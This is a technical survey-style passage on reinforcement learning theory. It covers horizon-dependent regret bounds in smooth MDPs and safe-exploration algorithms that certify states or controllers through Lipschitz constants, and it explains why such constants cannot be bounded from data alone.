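All these rates treat L_V as given. If an author knows only L_r and L_P, the bound on L_V from the recursion grows as L_P^H, and the regret bound inherits a factor of about L_P^(dH/(d+2)). The proof of the lower bound that *Local Linearity* cites, in full 2^H · K^((d+1)/(d+2)), is in an appendix to Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*. The factor they derive there is

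L_P^(d(H−2)/(d+2))

The proof hides a very steep one-step problem inside an MDP with moderate constants. States and actions each have d/2 dimensions, and the episode proceeds as follows:

1. The state starts at zero, and the first action becomes the second state. The agent can therefore choose any point in the d-dimensional space of state-action pairs for its second step.
2. The second transition evaluates a function f at that point, divides the result by 2L_P^(H−2), adds noise on the same tiny scale, and stores the sum in the first coordinate of the state.
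3. Each later transition multiplies the state by L_P. The actions have no further effect.
4. The agent receives a reward only at the last step, equal to the first coordinate.

The repeated multiplication restores the original scale, and the total reward is half of f plus noise. Because the second transition shrinks f so much, f can be about L_P^(H−2) times steeper than any single step of the MDP. The agent effectively faces a one-step problem with Lipschitz constant L_P^(H−2), and substituting this constant into the one-step rate gives the factor.

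The 2 in 2^H therefore stands for the dynamics constant L_P. The reward constant is 1 and does not compound. With L_P = 2 and d = 8, the proved factor is 2^(0.8(H−2)), and L_P would have to be about 2.4 for the regret to double with each added step. If L_P is 1, as for the cart, the factor is 1 and this argument gives no growth. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* requires L_P below 1, so it also excludes the instance in which regret grows.

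The effect is severe even when L_P is only slightly above 1. For d = 8, H = 100 and L_P = 1.05, the embedded problem has a constant of about 120. Reaching an average loss of 0.1 then takes around 4 × 10^26 episodes, compared with 10^10 for L_P = 1.

Maran and colleagues call the exponential growth "annoying but unavoidable", and it is unavoidable for the class of all Lipschitz MDPs. But the hard instance is unusual because it is unstable and the agent cannot correct its course after the second step. If a controller can push the state back at every step, Q* may be much flatter. The lower bound rules out a better theorem based on L_r and L_P alone, but it does not imply that a particular robot with L_P = 1.05 needs 10^26 episodes.

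### Stronger smoothness

One response is to assume more smoothness than a Lipschitz condition requires. For a whole number ν, a function has smoothness ν if its derivatives up to order ν are bounded, so ν = 1 is the Lipschitz case. When ν is larger, the agent can fit a polynomial in each cell instead of a constant. The error then shrinks as ε^ν, so wider cells give the same accuracy. With a generative model and a fixed horizon, *Projection by Convolution* reduces the sample count from η^(−(2+d)) to η^(−(2+d/ν)), which is optimal. For d = 8 and η = 0.1, that is 10^6 samples for ν = 2 and 10^4 for ν = 4, up to constants.

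Smoothness of this kind does not remove the exponential factor in H. In the hard instance, the later transitions only multiply the state by a number, and multiplication has derivatives of every order. What matters is how smoothness passes from one step to the next. The recursion for Q* takes a function f for the next step and returns

r(s, a) + expected value of max f(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This map is the Bellman optimality operator. Maran and colleagues defined two of the classes in the table, and *Local Linearity* added the mildly smooth class between them.

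| Class | Condition | Exponential lower bound in H |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly smooth | The operator turns smooth functions into smooth functions | Yes |
| Mildly smooth | The operator turns every bounded function into a smooth function | No |
| Strongly smooth | Rewards and transition densities are smooth in the state and action | No |

Lipschitz MDPs belong to the weakly smooth class with ν = 1. There, the steepness of the output may be a multiple C of the steepness of the input, and after H steps the multiple is C^H. In a mildly smooth MDP, the bound depends only on the size of f:

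steepness of the output ≤ C · (largest absolute value of f + 1)

Here steepness includes all derivatives up to order ν. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 2C at every step, so steepness no longer grows with the length of the episode.

### CINDERELLA

*Local Linearity* uses this property in an algorithm called CINDERELLA, which divides the state-action space into cells of width ε and represents Q in each cell by a polynomial. The agent estimates each cell's coefficients separately, by regression on its visits to that cell. Before each episode, it considers all coefficients within the margin of error, chooses those with the highest predicted reward from the starting state, and acts on them.

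The algorithm's general setting is a locally linearizable MDP, which has a partition and a list of features, both known to the agent, such that the Bellman operator's output is nearly linear in the features within each region. The remaining error I must be small, since regret can grow as I · K. Every MDP fits the definition with I = 1, but the guarantee is then trivial. With the polynomial terms as features, mildly smooth MDPs fit it with an error of about ε^ν.

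With N cells, the regret is about H(N√K + ε^ν · K), ignoring factors for the polynomials and for C. Applying an earlier algorithm, ELEANOR, to the same cells gives an extra factor of √N in the second term. That factor makes the best achievable bound grow at least linearly whenever d is 2ν or more. Without it, the best cell width gives

H · K^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)) + H^((2ν+2d)/ν)

which is sublinear in K for every d and ν, and polynomial in H. Maran and colleagues describe the mildly smooth class as the largest known to allow polynomial dependence on the horizon.

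A polynomial guarantee is not always more useful than an exponential one at realistic horizons, because the power can be very high. For d = 8 and ν = 1, the second term is H^18, or 10^36 for H = 100. The proof needs cells narrow enough to keep approximation errors from adding up over the episode, and the guarantee is vacuous until K is large enough to allow them. At L_P = 1.05, the exponential lower bound requires only about 4 × 10^16 episodes before the average loss starts to fall.

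The dimension also counts twice in the exponent of K. The best lower bound, K^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), comes from one-step problems. For d = 8 and ν = 2, it corresponds to η^(−6) episodes, compared with η^(−10) for CINDERELLA. The gap arises because the agent fits the values at one step to its own estimates for the next step. Those estimates depend on the same data, so the proof has to cover every value function the agent might have estimated.

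Vakili and Olkhovskaya reported a bound that closes this gap for kernel-based MDPs at NeurIPS 2023. *Projection by Convolution* cited the result as optimal, but *Local Linearity* disputes the proof because it covers only value functions restricted to one region, although the next state can land in any region. If the objection is correct, it remains open whether learning over many steps is harder than the one-step problem.

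CINDERELLA is also a theoretical construction, since no known method solves its optimization problem in polynomial time. LEGENDRE-LSVI, from *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, runs in polynomial time, but it needs a strongly smooth MDP, and its regret bound is sublinear only if ν is at least about d. The paper tests it on two simulated systems, each with two state variables and one action. In both, learning with orthogonal Legendre polynomials of degree 3 produced a good policy, while learning with ordinary polynomials of the same degree made little progress in 500 episodes. Both systems had Gaussian noise, which is one way to get the smooth transition densities the theory requires.

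### What the noise has to do

Mild smoothness strongly restricts the transition noise, because f may be any bounded function, even a discontinuous one. For ν = 1, it amounts to a Lipschitz reward and the total variation condition on the dynamics. The deterministic cart is outside the class because it fails the total variation condition, even though its L_P is only 1.

The noise need not have a smooth density. In an example from *Local Linearity*, the next state is uniformly distributed over an interval that shifts with the current state. This MDP is mildly smooth with ν = 1 but not strongly smooth, because the density jumps at the ends of the interval. A higher ν requires the expected value of f to have more derivatives, which Gaussian noise provides.

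The bound also depends on the amount of noise. If the cart's wheels slip by 1 cm, C is about 80, twice the total variation constant, because f may range from −1 to 1. The proof's main bound applies only after at least (2CH)^((2ν+2d)/ν) episodes. With ν = 1, d = 2 and H = 20, that is about 10^21 episodes, and a slip of 1 mm raises it to 10^27. Actual learning may be far faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A higher ν improves the exponent of K, but C grows as 1/σ^ν for noise with standard deviation σ.

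The noise must also reach every part of the state. Many simulators compute the next position exactly from the current position and speed, and add noise only to the forces. The probability of an event defined by the next position then still jumps from 0 to 1, however noisy the speed is. Linear systems with Gaussian noise in all state variables satisfy even the strong condition. Deterministic simulators, precise position control and mechanical systems with noise only in the motors generally do not, and the polynomial guarantee is unavailable for them.

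## How a Lipschitz constant certifies states that have not been tried

A safety certificate has to rule out bad trials from the start, even in states that the agent has never visited, whereas a regret bound allows them as long as they become rare. The certificate uses the lower bound from the distance rule, applied to a safety function g instead of the reward. A state or action x is safe if g(x) is at least a threshold b.

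### The SafeOpt rule

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this bound into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It handles one-step problems in which the agent picks a setting, sees a noisy measurement of its value, and must never pick a setting whose true value is below b. One of the paper's test cases is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

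SafeOpt starts from a seed set of settings known to be safe. For every setting x, it computes a confidence interval from l(x) to u(x) that should contain g(x). The intervals come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at each point and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. The algorithm then certifies a new setting x′ if some certified setting x satisfies

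l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ b

Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the Lipschitz constant of g. Suppose l(x) = 0.6, b = 0 and L = 2. The rule certifies every setting within a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.3. If the true constant is 4, g can reach zero at a distance of 0.15, and settings beyond that may be unsafe. At 0.25, the rule gives a lower bound of 0.1, but the true value could be as low as −0.4.

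The certified set grows in stages, because each newly certified setting can be measured and then used to certify others. At each trial, SafeOpt selects the setting with the widest interval from those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the certified set. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that always tries the most promising certified setting. The simpler method sometimes skipped low-reward settings at the edge of the certified set and got stuck at a local optimum.

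Even a perfect explorer cannot certify every safe setting this way. If repeated measurements determine g only to within ε, measurements at x can certify x′ only if g(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) is at least b. Applying this test repeatedly, starting from the seed set, gives the largest set the agent can hope to certify. The SafeOpt theorem therefore compares the agent with the best setting in this reachable set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after finitely many trials the agent identifies a setting whose value is within ε of the best setting's value. If a band of unsafe settings separates two safe regions, the agent stays in the region where it started, even if the other contains much better settings.

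### Certifying a route as well as a state

SafeOpt can jump to any certified setting, whereas an agent in an MDP has to travel. A safe state is useless if every path to it crosses unsafe ground, and it is a trap if there is no safe way out. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, address this with an algorithm called CoLSafe-MDP. It takes four things as given:

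- a finite number of states;
- known, deterministic transitions;
- a starting set of safe states;
- a known Lipschitz constant L for both the reward and the safety function.

The agent has to learn only the reward and g, and it receives a noisy measurement of both in every state it visits.

To estimate g(s), the algorithm averages all measurements taken within a distance λ of s, called the bandwidth. The confidence interval extends on either side of this average by

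β(s) = Lλ + noise term

The first term covers the error from using other states' measurements. A state at distance λ can differ from s by up to Lλ, and all the nearby states may differ in the same direction, so averaging more of them does not help. The noise term does shrink with more data. When all N nearby measurements count equally, it is

(σ/N) · √(1 + N) · √(2 ln(2|S| · √(1 + N)/δ))

where σ describes the size of the measurement noise and |S| is the number of states. For large N, this is roughly proportional to 1/√N.

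Murali and colleagues ran their first experiment on a grid of 400 cells, with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. With these values, β is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten, 0.10 after a hundred and 0.086 after a thousand. It never falls below Lλ = 0.08. A smaller bandwidth λ lowers this limit, but fewer measurements count towards each average. If λ is shorter than the distance between neighbouring cells, the agent can learn about a cell only by visiting it.

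A new measurement changes the running sums behind the averages only for states within the bandwidth, so the computation per update does not grow with the amount of data. For a Gaussian process, it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements than a Gaussian process does.

A state s joins the certified set if it passes three checks:

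1. Some state s′ that was already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ b.
2. The agent can reach s from the existing set in one move.
3. The agent can return from s to the existing set through states that all pass the first check.

L appears twice in this procedure, in the width of the interval and in the first check. If λ = 1 and the new state is one unit away, the estimate at s′ must exceed b by 2L plus the noise term. With L = 0.08 and a hundred measurements, this margin is about 0.18.

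The safety theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g is at least b in every state the agent visits. The proof is by induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, all confidence intervals are correct at all times, so g(s′) is at least l(s′). By the Lipschitz condition, g(s) is at least l(s′) − L · d(s, s′), and the first check requires this bound to be at least b. Every new state is therefore safe if the earlier ones were, and the agent moves only between certified states.

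Exploration ends once every interval in the certified set is at most 2β̄ wide, where the user chooses a target β̄ above Lλ. The agent then maximizes reward within that set, and the resulting policy loses at most 2β̄/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy confined to the safe states. If γ = 0.99 and Lλ = 0.08, this bound cannot go below 16, while the total discounted reward is at most 100 when each reward is between 0 and 1. A larger L therefore weakens the guarantee on reward and also restricts how far the agent can explore.

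### A simulated rover on Mars

Murali and colleagues also tested the algorithm on terrain data from a Mars orbiter, using a 40 × 40 grid around a crater. The safety function is minus the tangent of the ground's slope angle, and the threshold b is about −0.55, which corresponds to a slope of 29 degrees. One sixth of the cells are unsafe. They compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes.

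| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Unsafe visits while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward afterwards | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The third row cannot be right as it stands, because a 40 × 40 grid has 1,600 cells, of which only about 1,330 are safe. Either the count or the grid size is wrong, or the count refers to something other than distinct cells. The paper's claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states is therefore uncertain.

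Murali and colleagues set the Lipschitz constant L to 0.08 for a synthetic grid with random values, then used the same value for Mars. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, this L implies that the ground takes at least seven cells to steepen from flat to 29 degrees. A crater wall could easily steepen faster, and the paper reports no comparison of L with the terrain. The simulated rover had no accidents, which is encouraging, but it could also have avoided them with an L that was too small, if it happened to miss the places where the slope changes fastest.

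The experiment also does little to test the return check. The simulated rover can move up, down, left and right, and it can undo every move. It can therefore return from any cell it enters from the certified set, and the return check never excludes anything. The check would matter for a rover that can slide down a slope but cannot climb it.

### When the motion is uncertain

Rovers can skid, so it is a strong assumption that the agent knows the exact result of every move. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, relax this assumption by allowing random transitions with known probabilities. In the version for finitely many states, the agent may enter a state only if it can get there and back without leaving the safe set, despite the randomness. They derive their Lipschitz constant from an assumed bound on the RKHS norm of the safety function, with distances defined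 by the kernel.

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) assume no model of the dynamics. Their method certifies controllers instead of states. It uses trial runs to estimate how likely the system is to be in the safe region at each moment under a given controller, then extends these estimates to similar controllers. It still needs one controller known to be safe, one that allows the system to be reset, and bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset probabilities, which limit how quickly those probabilities can change.

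Their definition of safety is also weaker than it may sound, because it applies to each moment separately. A controller can be safe with 99% probability at every moment and still have a chance much higher than 1% of leaving the safe region at some point during the run.

### Certifying a controller on a grid

Whether a leaning pendulum is safe depends on what the controller does next. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore certifies a region of states for a particular policy π. It uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a bowl above its lowest point. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate for v.

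Consider all states where v is at most some level c. If one step under the policy always lowers v from any of these states other than the goal, the system can never leave the region, and it eventually converges to the goal. To establish this, one has to check that

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every such x, where f gives the next state. There are infinitely many states to check, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check the points of a grid and demand a larger decrease:

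u(x) < v(x) − L_Δ · τ

Here u(x) is an upper confidence bound on v at the next state, and τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The constant is

L_Δ = L_v · L_f · (1 + L_π) + L_v

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the starting state by τ moves the next state by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ, and this changes v there by at most L_v times as much. The final L_v allows for the change in v at the starting state itself. A decrease larger than L_Δ · τ at a grid point therefore guarantees some decrease at all the states around it.

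For the cart, x is its distance from the 0.8 metre mark, v = x², and the policy halves x at every step. Each step lowers v by 0.75x². The steepest slope of v on the track is 1.6, at the far end, so L_Δ is 1.6 · 1.5 + 1.6 = 4. With grid points one centimetre apart, τ is 0.005 and the required decrease is 0.02. The cart achieves this only when it is more than 16 cm from the mark. A grid a hundred times finer reduces this threshold to 1.6 cm.

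The check fails near the mark at any grid spacing, because v falls to zero at the mark but the required margin does not. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy already known to stabilize the system in a small region around the goal, and this region has to cover the gap. In their experiment, they also replace the global constant L_v with local values. Doing the same for the cart shrinks the gap on the one-centimetre grid to less than 4 cm, because v is nearly flat close to the mark.

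The number of grid points is a more serious obstacle. At a spacing of 0.01, a cube of side 1 has 100 cells along each axis, which makes 10^8 cells in 4 dimensions and 10^24 in 12. A common quadrotor model has 12 state variables. At a billion checks a second, checking every cell takes a tenth of a second in 4 dimensions and about 30 million years in 12.

The same spacing gives a weaker check in higher dimensions. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by summing the differences along all axes, so τ grows from 0.02 in 4 dimensions to 0.06 in 12. To keep τ at 0.005, as on the cart's track, a 12-dimensional grid needs 1,200 cells along each axis, or about 9 × 10^36 in total. Doubling L_Δ weakens the check as much as doubling τ, so the spacing has to halve, which multiplies the number of cells by 16 in 4 dimensions and by 4,096 in 12.

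Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, which has only two state variables. The agent started with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, it had certified a much larger region for its neural-network policy, and the pendulum never fell. However, they fixed the multiplier that sets the width of the confidence intervals at 2, because the theoretical intervals are so wide that learning is slow. With this value, the check holds with high probability at each state separately, but the guarantee for the whole region requires it to hold at all states at once.

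An agent can also certify states without a grid. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that algorithms like SafeOpt become impractical above about three dimensions if they have to list every setting on a grid. Their alternative searches directly inside the balls that the Lipschitz rule certifies around measured points. This avoids the list, but the number of measurements needed to cover the space still grows rapidly with dimension. Even if every measurement certifies a ball of radius 0.3, covering a cube of side 1 takes at least 25 measurements in 4 dimensions and at least 1.4 million in 12.

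### When the constant is wrong

The certified region depends strongly on L. Suppose g is 0.6 at the starting point and falls by 1 for each unit of distance, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. With b = 0, every point up to a distance of 0.6 is safe. The agent can measure g without noise at points 0.05 apart, and it measures every point that it has certified.

| Assumed L | Distance certified from the first measurement | Farthest point finally certified |
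|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | Unsafe points, from the first step |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 13 or more | 0 | 0 |

With L = 0.5, the certificate is false, and the first measurement doesn't reveal the error. More data at the same point can even lead the agent to certify more unsafe states. In the SafeOpt example, suppose that g(x) is really 0.7 and the true constant is 4, but the agent assumes 2. As it repeats the measurement, l(x) rises from 0.6 towards 0.7 and the certified distance grows from 0.3 towards 0.35, although safety is assured only up to 0.175. In CoLSafe-MDP, an L that is too small also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. As with a bad guess in the track example, the agent may discover the error by having an accident.

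If L is too large, everything the agent certifies is still safe, but it certifies less. Exploration stops when, at every certified point, the remaining margin l − b is smaller than L times the distance to the nearest uncertified point. In the table, exploration stops after a quarter of the safe distance with L = 10, and with L = 13 the agent never leaves its starting point. Brogat-Motte and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their smoothness bounds, where overestimating preserves safety but slows exploration.

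If the safety function jumps, its Lipschitz constant L is infinite, and the agent can certify only the points it already knows to be safe.

Sui and colleagues mention that in practice one can set L to infinity and still explore, by certifying x′ whenever its own lower confidence bound l(x′) is at least b. This works because the Gaussian process also predicts values at untried points. The width of its confidence intervals depends on an assumed kernel and an upper bound B on the function's RKHS norm, so the kernel and B replace L. On a finite set of settings, many common kernels give every function a finite norm. Assuming that some bound exists then rules out no function, and safety depends entirely on the value chosen for B. Fiedler and colleagues consider B much harder to choose than L, because an engineer can interpret L as the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can change.

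### What 1 − δ covers

Fiedler and colleagues stress that when a guarantee holds "with probability at least 95%", the probability concerns only how the data arise, mainly the measurement noise. It does not cover every reason the certificate might fail. The safety function is fixed and must satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the probability describes repeated runs of the algorithm on that function with fresh noise. With δ = 0.05, the agent may visit an unsafe state in at most about 50 of every 1,000 such runs.

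If the true function is steeper than L allows, the theorem does not apply, and the share of unsafe runs can be as high as 100%. In the SafeOpt example, a setting at a distance of 0.25 with a true value of −0.4 is unsafe in every run, whatever the noise.

Choosing a smaller δ does not protect against this. With the CoLSafe-MDP settings on the 400-cell grid and a hundred nearby measurements, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million widens the interval by less than 0.01 on each side. Doubling L from 0.08 to 0.16 widens it by 0.08 and also doubles the amount the rule subtracts for distance. A certificate with a δ of one in a million can therefore be much less cautious than one with a δ of 0.05 and a larger L.

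Fiedler and colleagues also propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety guarantee contains no δ. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound E, and it certifies x′ if a measurement y at x satisfies

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ b

Under these assumptions, every trial is safe with certainty, because LoSBO uses the Gaussian process's predictions only to choose which certified setting to try next. But if L is too small, this guarantee fails in the same way as the others.

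An overall probability of safety also requires a judgement about L. If an engineer is 90% confident that L is large enough, and the theorem allows a failure rate of δ = 5% when it is, the overall chance of an unsafe visit could be as high as 14.5%. Of this, 10 percentage points come from the engineer's doubt about L and 4.5 from δ.

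## Where the number for the constant comes from

All of these certificates need a value for L before the agent's first trial. An engineer might take it from measurements, a statistical fit or physics. Measurements alone cannot supply it, because any finite set of them is consistent with arbitrarily large constants.

### Why data bound the constant only from below

Two noise-free measurements of a function prove that its Lipschitz constant L is at least the slope between them, but no number of measurements can prove an upper bound on L. Suppose an agent has measured a function f at N points, and we add to f a spike that has height h at an unmeasured point z and falls linearly to zero at a distance w from z. If w is smaller than the distance from z to the nearest measured point, the new function equals f at every measured point, so the agent would have collected the same data from it. Its Lipschitz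 constant is at least h/w − L_f, where L_f is the constant of f, and we can make this bound as large as we like by making the spike narrower.

The argument also covers noisy data and agents that choose their points at random or in response to earlier results. As with the hidden ball, there is always some small cell that the agent has almost no chance of visiting, and the spike can go there. Any procedure then almost always returns the same estimate with the spike as without it, so no procedure can give a finite upper bound that holds with, say, 95% confidence for every Lipschitz function.

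In a safety problem, the hidden feature can be small. Suppose the safety function g is 0.6 along a one-metre track, except at one place where it dips to −0.1 and recovers within 2 mm. The threshold b is 0. The sides of the dip have a slope of 700 per metre. If the dip lies between two centimetre marks, measurements at all the marks give 0.6, and the largest observed slope is zero. A hundred measurements at random positions have an 82% chance of missing the dip.

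A stronger smoothness assumption bounds L only in terms of another unknown constant. Suppose the slope of g changes by at most C per metre, and neighbouring measurements are a distance s apart. Somewhere between two neighbours, the slope equals the average slope calculated from their measurements, so it cannot exceed that average by more than C·s anywhere between them. This gives an upper bound on L, but it requires a value for C, and data bound C only from below, for the same reason that they bound L only from below.

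### What the estimators guarantee

The simplest estimate of L is the largest slope between any two measurements. Without noise, it never exceeds L, and it approaches L as the measurements fill the space. Noise can make it far too high. On a flat function, errors of +0.01 and −0.01 at two points a millimetre apart produce a slope of 20 per metre. Such an overestimate depends only on the noise, so it gives no assurance about steep places the agent has missed.

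The LACKI rule ("lazily adapted constant kinky inference"), which Calliess and colleagues published in 2020, corrects for noise. If no measurement error exceeds E, the rule subtracts 2E from each difference before dividing by the distance:

estimate = largest value of (|y_i − y_j| − 2E) / D(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of measurements

If E is correct, the true values at the two points differ by at least |y_i − y_j| − 2E, so none of these ratios can exceed L. The estimate is therefore either too low or exactly right, whatever the sample size.

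Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, use such estimates to predict a function's value at new points by taking the midpoint between the distance rule's upper and lower bounds. They prove that this method is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data filling the space, the predictions converge to the true function, even with bounded random noise. For a finite sample, their worst-case error bounds still require a value of L at or above the true constant.

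Other methods extrapolate beyond the largest observed slope. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) computes the slopes between all pairs of archived measurements and treats them as draws from a distribution whose upper end is L. It estimates this distribution by replacing each slope with a small smooth hump and adding up the humps, so the result extends slightly past the largest slope. The estimate of L is the highest slope at which the estimated density exceeds a small threshold.

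On five test functions of one variable, this estimate was above L in every run. With 100 measurements and a threshold of 0.01, it was too high by 2% to 7% on average. The theorem in the paper covers something else. For a twice differentiable function of m variables and n uniformly random measurements, it shows that some pair has a slope of at least

(1 − η)L − C₀η

with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−nκη^(2m−1)), where C₀ and κ are constants. This limits how far the largest observed slope falls short of L, but does not put the estimate above L. The direction matters, because Chakrabarty and colleagues use the estimate to design a stabilizing controller. They prove that a controller designed for too large a constant also works for the true system, and they note that an underestimate gives no such assurance. The "provably high probability" that their abstract claims for the controllers therefore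 depends on the overestimation seen in the tests.

They also assume that the data come from a region that includes the steepest part of the function. The steepest slope of 1.5·sin(q) is 1.5, at q = 0. Measurements between q = 1 and q = 2 never show a slope above 0.81, however many there are. Archived data from normal operation may well miss the steepest part, since operators avoid extreme conditions.

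Extreme-value methods, which Wood and Zhang applied to this problem in 1996, use only the largest slopes. The engineer draws many batches of measurements, records the largest slope in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard form for the maxima of a bounded quantity. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of L, with a confidence interval. The confidence level is correct only if the slopes near the maximum follow the assumed form and the batches are large enough to show it. A goodness-of-fit test can reject a poor fit to the observed slopes, but it cannot check slopes that no batch contains. On the track with the hidden dip, most small batches have a largest slope of zero.

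Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, accepts the limitation and, despite the title, constructs a lower bound. The method uses a random simulation that the user can repeat several times at each chosen point. For each candidate constant λ, it finds the function with that constant closest to the average results, with distance measured in standard errors. It rejects λ if even this function is too far away. The smallest λ not rejected is the lower confidence bound.

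For example, suppose the averages at two points 0.1 apart are 0.5 and 0.7, each with a standard error of 0.02. The observed slope is 2, and the 95% lower bound is about 1.4. Keslin proves that, as the number of points grows, the test eventually rejects every constant below the true constant, L. The paper also suggests lowering the confidence level so that the bound overestimates L more often. In the example, a level of 50% gives 1.7 and a level of 10% gives 1.9. At any level, though, the bound cannot exceed the largest slope between the averages, because a function with that slope passes through all of them. The bound can therefore exceed L only when noise has exaggerated a slope.

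### A motion plan that depends on the estimate

In 2020, Knuth, Chou, Ozay and Berenson built a planner for robots with learned dynamics models, using an extreme-value estimate of the Lipschitz constant of the model's error. The error is the difference between the true dynamics and the model, and the planner needs to know how large it can be at states and actions outside the training data. The error can be measured at the training points. At any other point, it can exceed the error at the nearest training point by at most the distance between the two points times the Lipschitz constant.

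The planner keeps the robot within a fixed distance of the training data, in a region where this bound is small. It also requires a feedback rule that can correct the possible error at each step, so the robot needs at least as many controls as state variables. If the estimated constant is large enough, the robot stays clear of obstacles, reaches the goal and remains near it. It did so in demonstrations on learned models of a quadrotor and a seven-joint arm. With a planner that used the same models but ignored the error bound, the robot sometimes left its planned path and became unsafe.

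The safety guarantee depends on the estimate of the constant. Suppose the model is off by at most 1 mm at the training points, and the robot stays within 20 mm of them. If the error constant is estimated at 0.1, the error bound is 3 mm, and a planner might accept a path with 5 mm of clearance. But if the true constant is 0.5, the error can reach 11 mm. The stated probability of safety is the confidence level of the extreme-value fit, so it does not account for the chance that the assumed distribution is wrong.

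An upper bound on the model's own constant is easy to prove, because a neural network is a formula with known weights that determines the output at every input, including those never sampled. The simplest method multiplies the constants of the layers. For example, three layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 8, provided the activation functions between them have slopes of at most 1. More elaborate methods, such as the semidefinite programs that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, give tighter bounds.

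Such a bound is exactly what a certificate needs when the network is the controller, as with the constant L_π in the grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues. When the network is a model of the plant, the physical system under control, the bound covers only one of two terms:

constant of the plant ≤ constant of the model + constant of the error

A network trained on the centimetre readings from the track could output 0.6 everywhere and have a certified Lipschitz constant of zero, even though the real safety function has a slope of 700 per metre at the dip.

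### Measuring the constant without accidents

Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L during safe learning is circular. The agent needs L to decide which trials are safe, but it can estimate L only from trials that must themselves be safe. At the start it can measure slopes only within its seed set, while the certificate applies L outside that set.

Functions are often steepest where they become unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant factor at each step. The system is stable with a factor of 0.9999 and unstable with 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 has shrunk to about 0.00005 in the first case and grown to about 22,000 in the second. An agent tuning this factor from the stable side would see performance change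 gradually until the system was almost unstable.

Some researchers conclude that the agent should estimate the Lipschitz constant only locally, since a constant that also holds in the unsafe region would make it far too cautious. This helps with exploration, but the local region still has to include the settings the agent is about to certify, where it has no measurements yet.

### A correct constant and unsafe runs

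A correct L does not make the certificate valid if another part of it is wrong. SafeOpt also needs a multiplier that sets the width of its confidence intervals. The theoretical value depends on the RKHS norm and is often so large that the agent barely explores. Fiedler and colleagues found no earlier implementation that used this value. Programmers used a fixed number instead, usually 2, 3 or 4.

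A test of this practice ran each algorithm 10,000 times, with fresh noise each time, on each of 100 random functions of one variable with an RKHS norm of 10. L was set to the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid, plus 10%, so it did not cause any of the failures. With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt violated safety in 28.62% of runs on the worst function and 3.95% of runs on average across all functions. Someone tuning a real machine has only one function and does not know whether it is closer to the average or the worst case.

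The table compares this version with others that compute the multiplier from an assumed bound B on the RKHS norm, with a target failure rate of at most 1%. Performance is how far the chosen setting's value exceeds the safety threshold, divided by the largest possible excess.

| Algorithm | Never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
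| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

With the correct norm there were no accidents, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. Doubling the bound as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds.

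LoSBO avoids the trade-off because its safety depends only on L and the noise bound E. The user can therefore choose an optimistic multiplier, or change it during the run, without affecting safety. In the experiments, both algorithms used a multiplier of 2, and LoSBO performed slightly better than SafeOpt.

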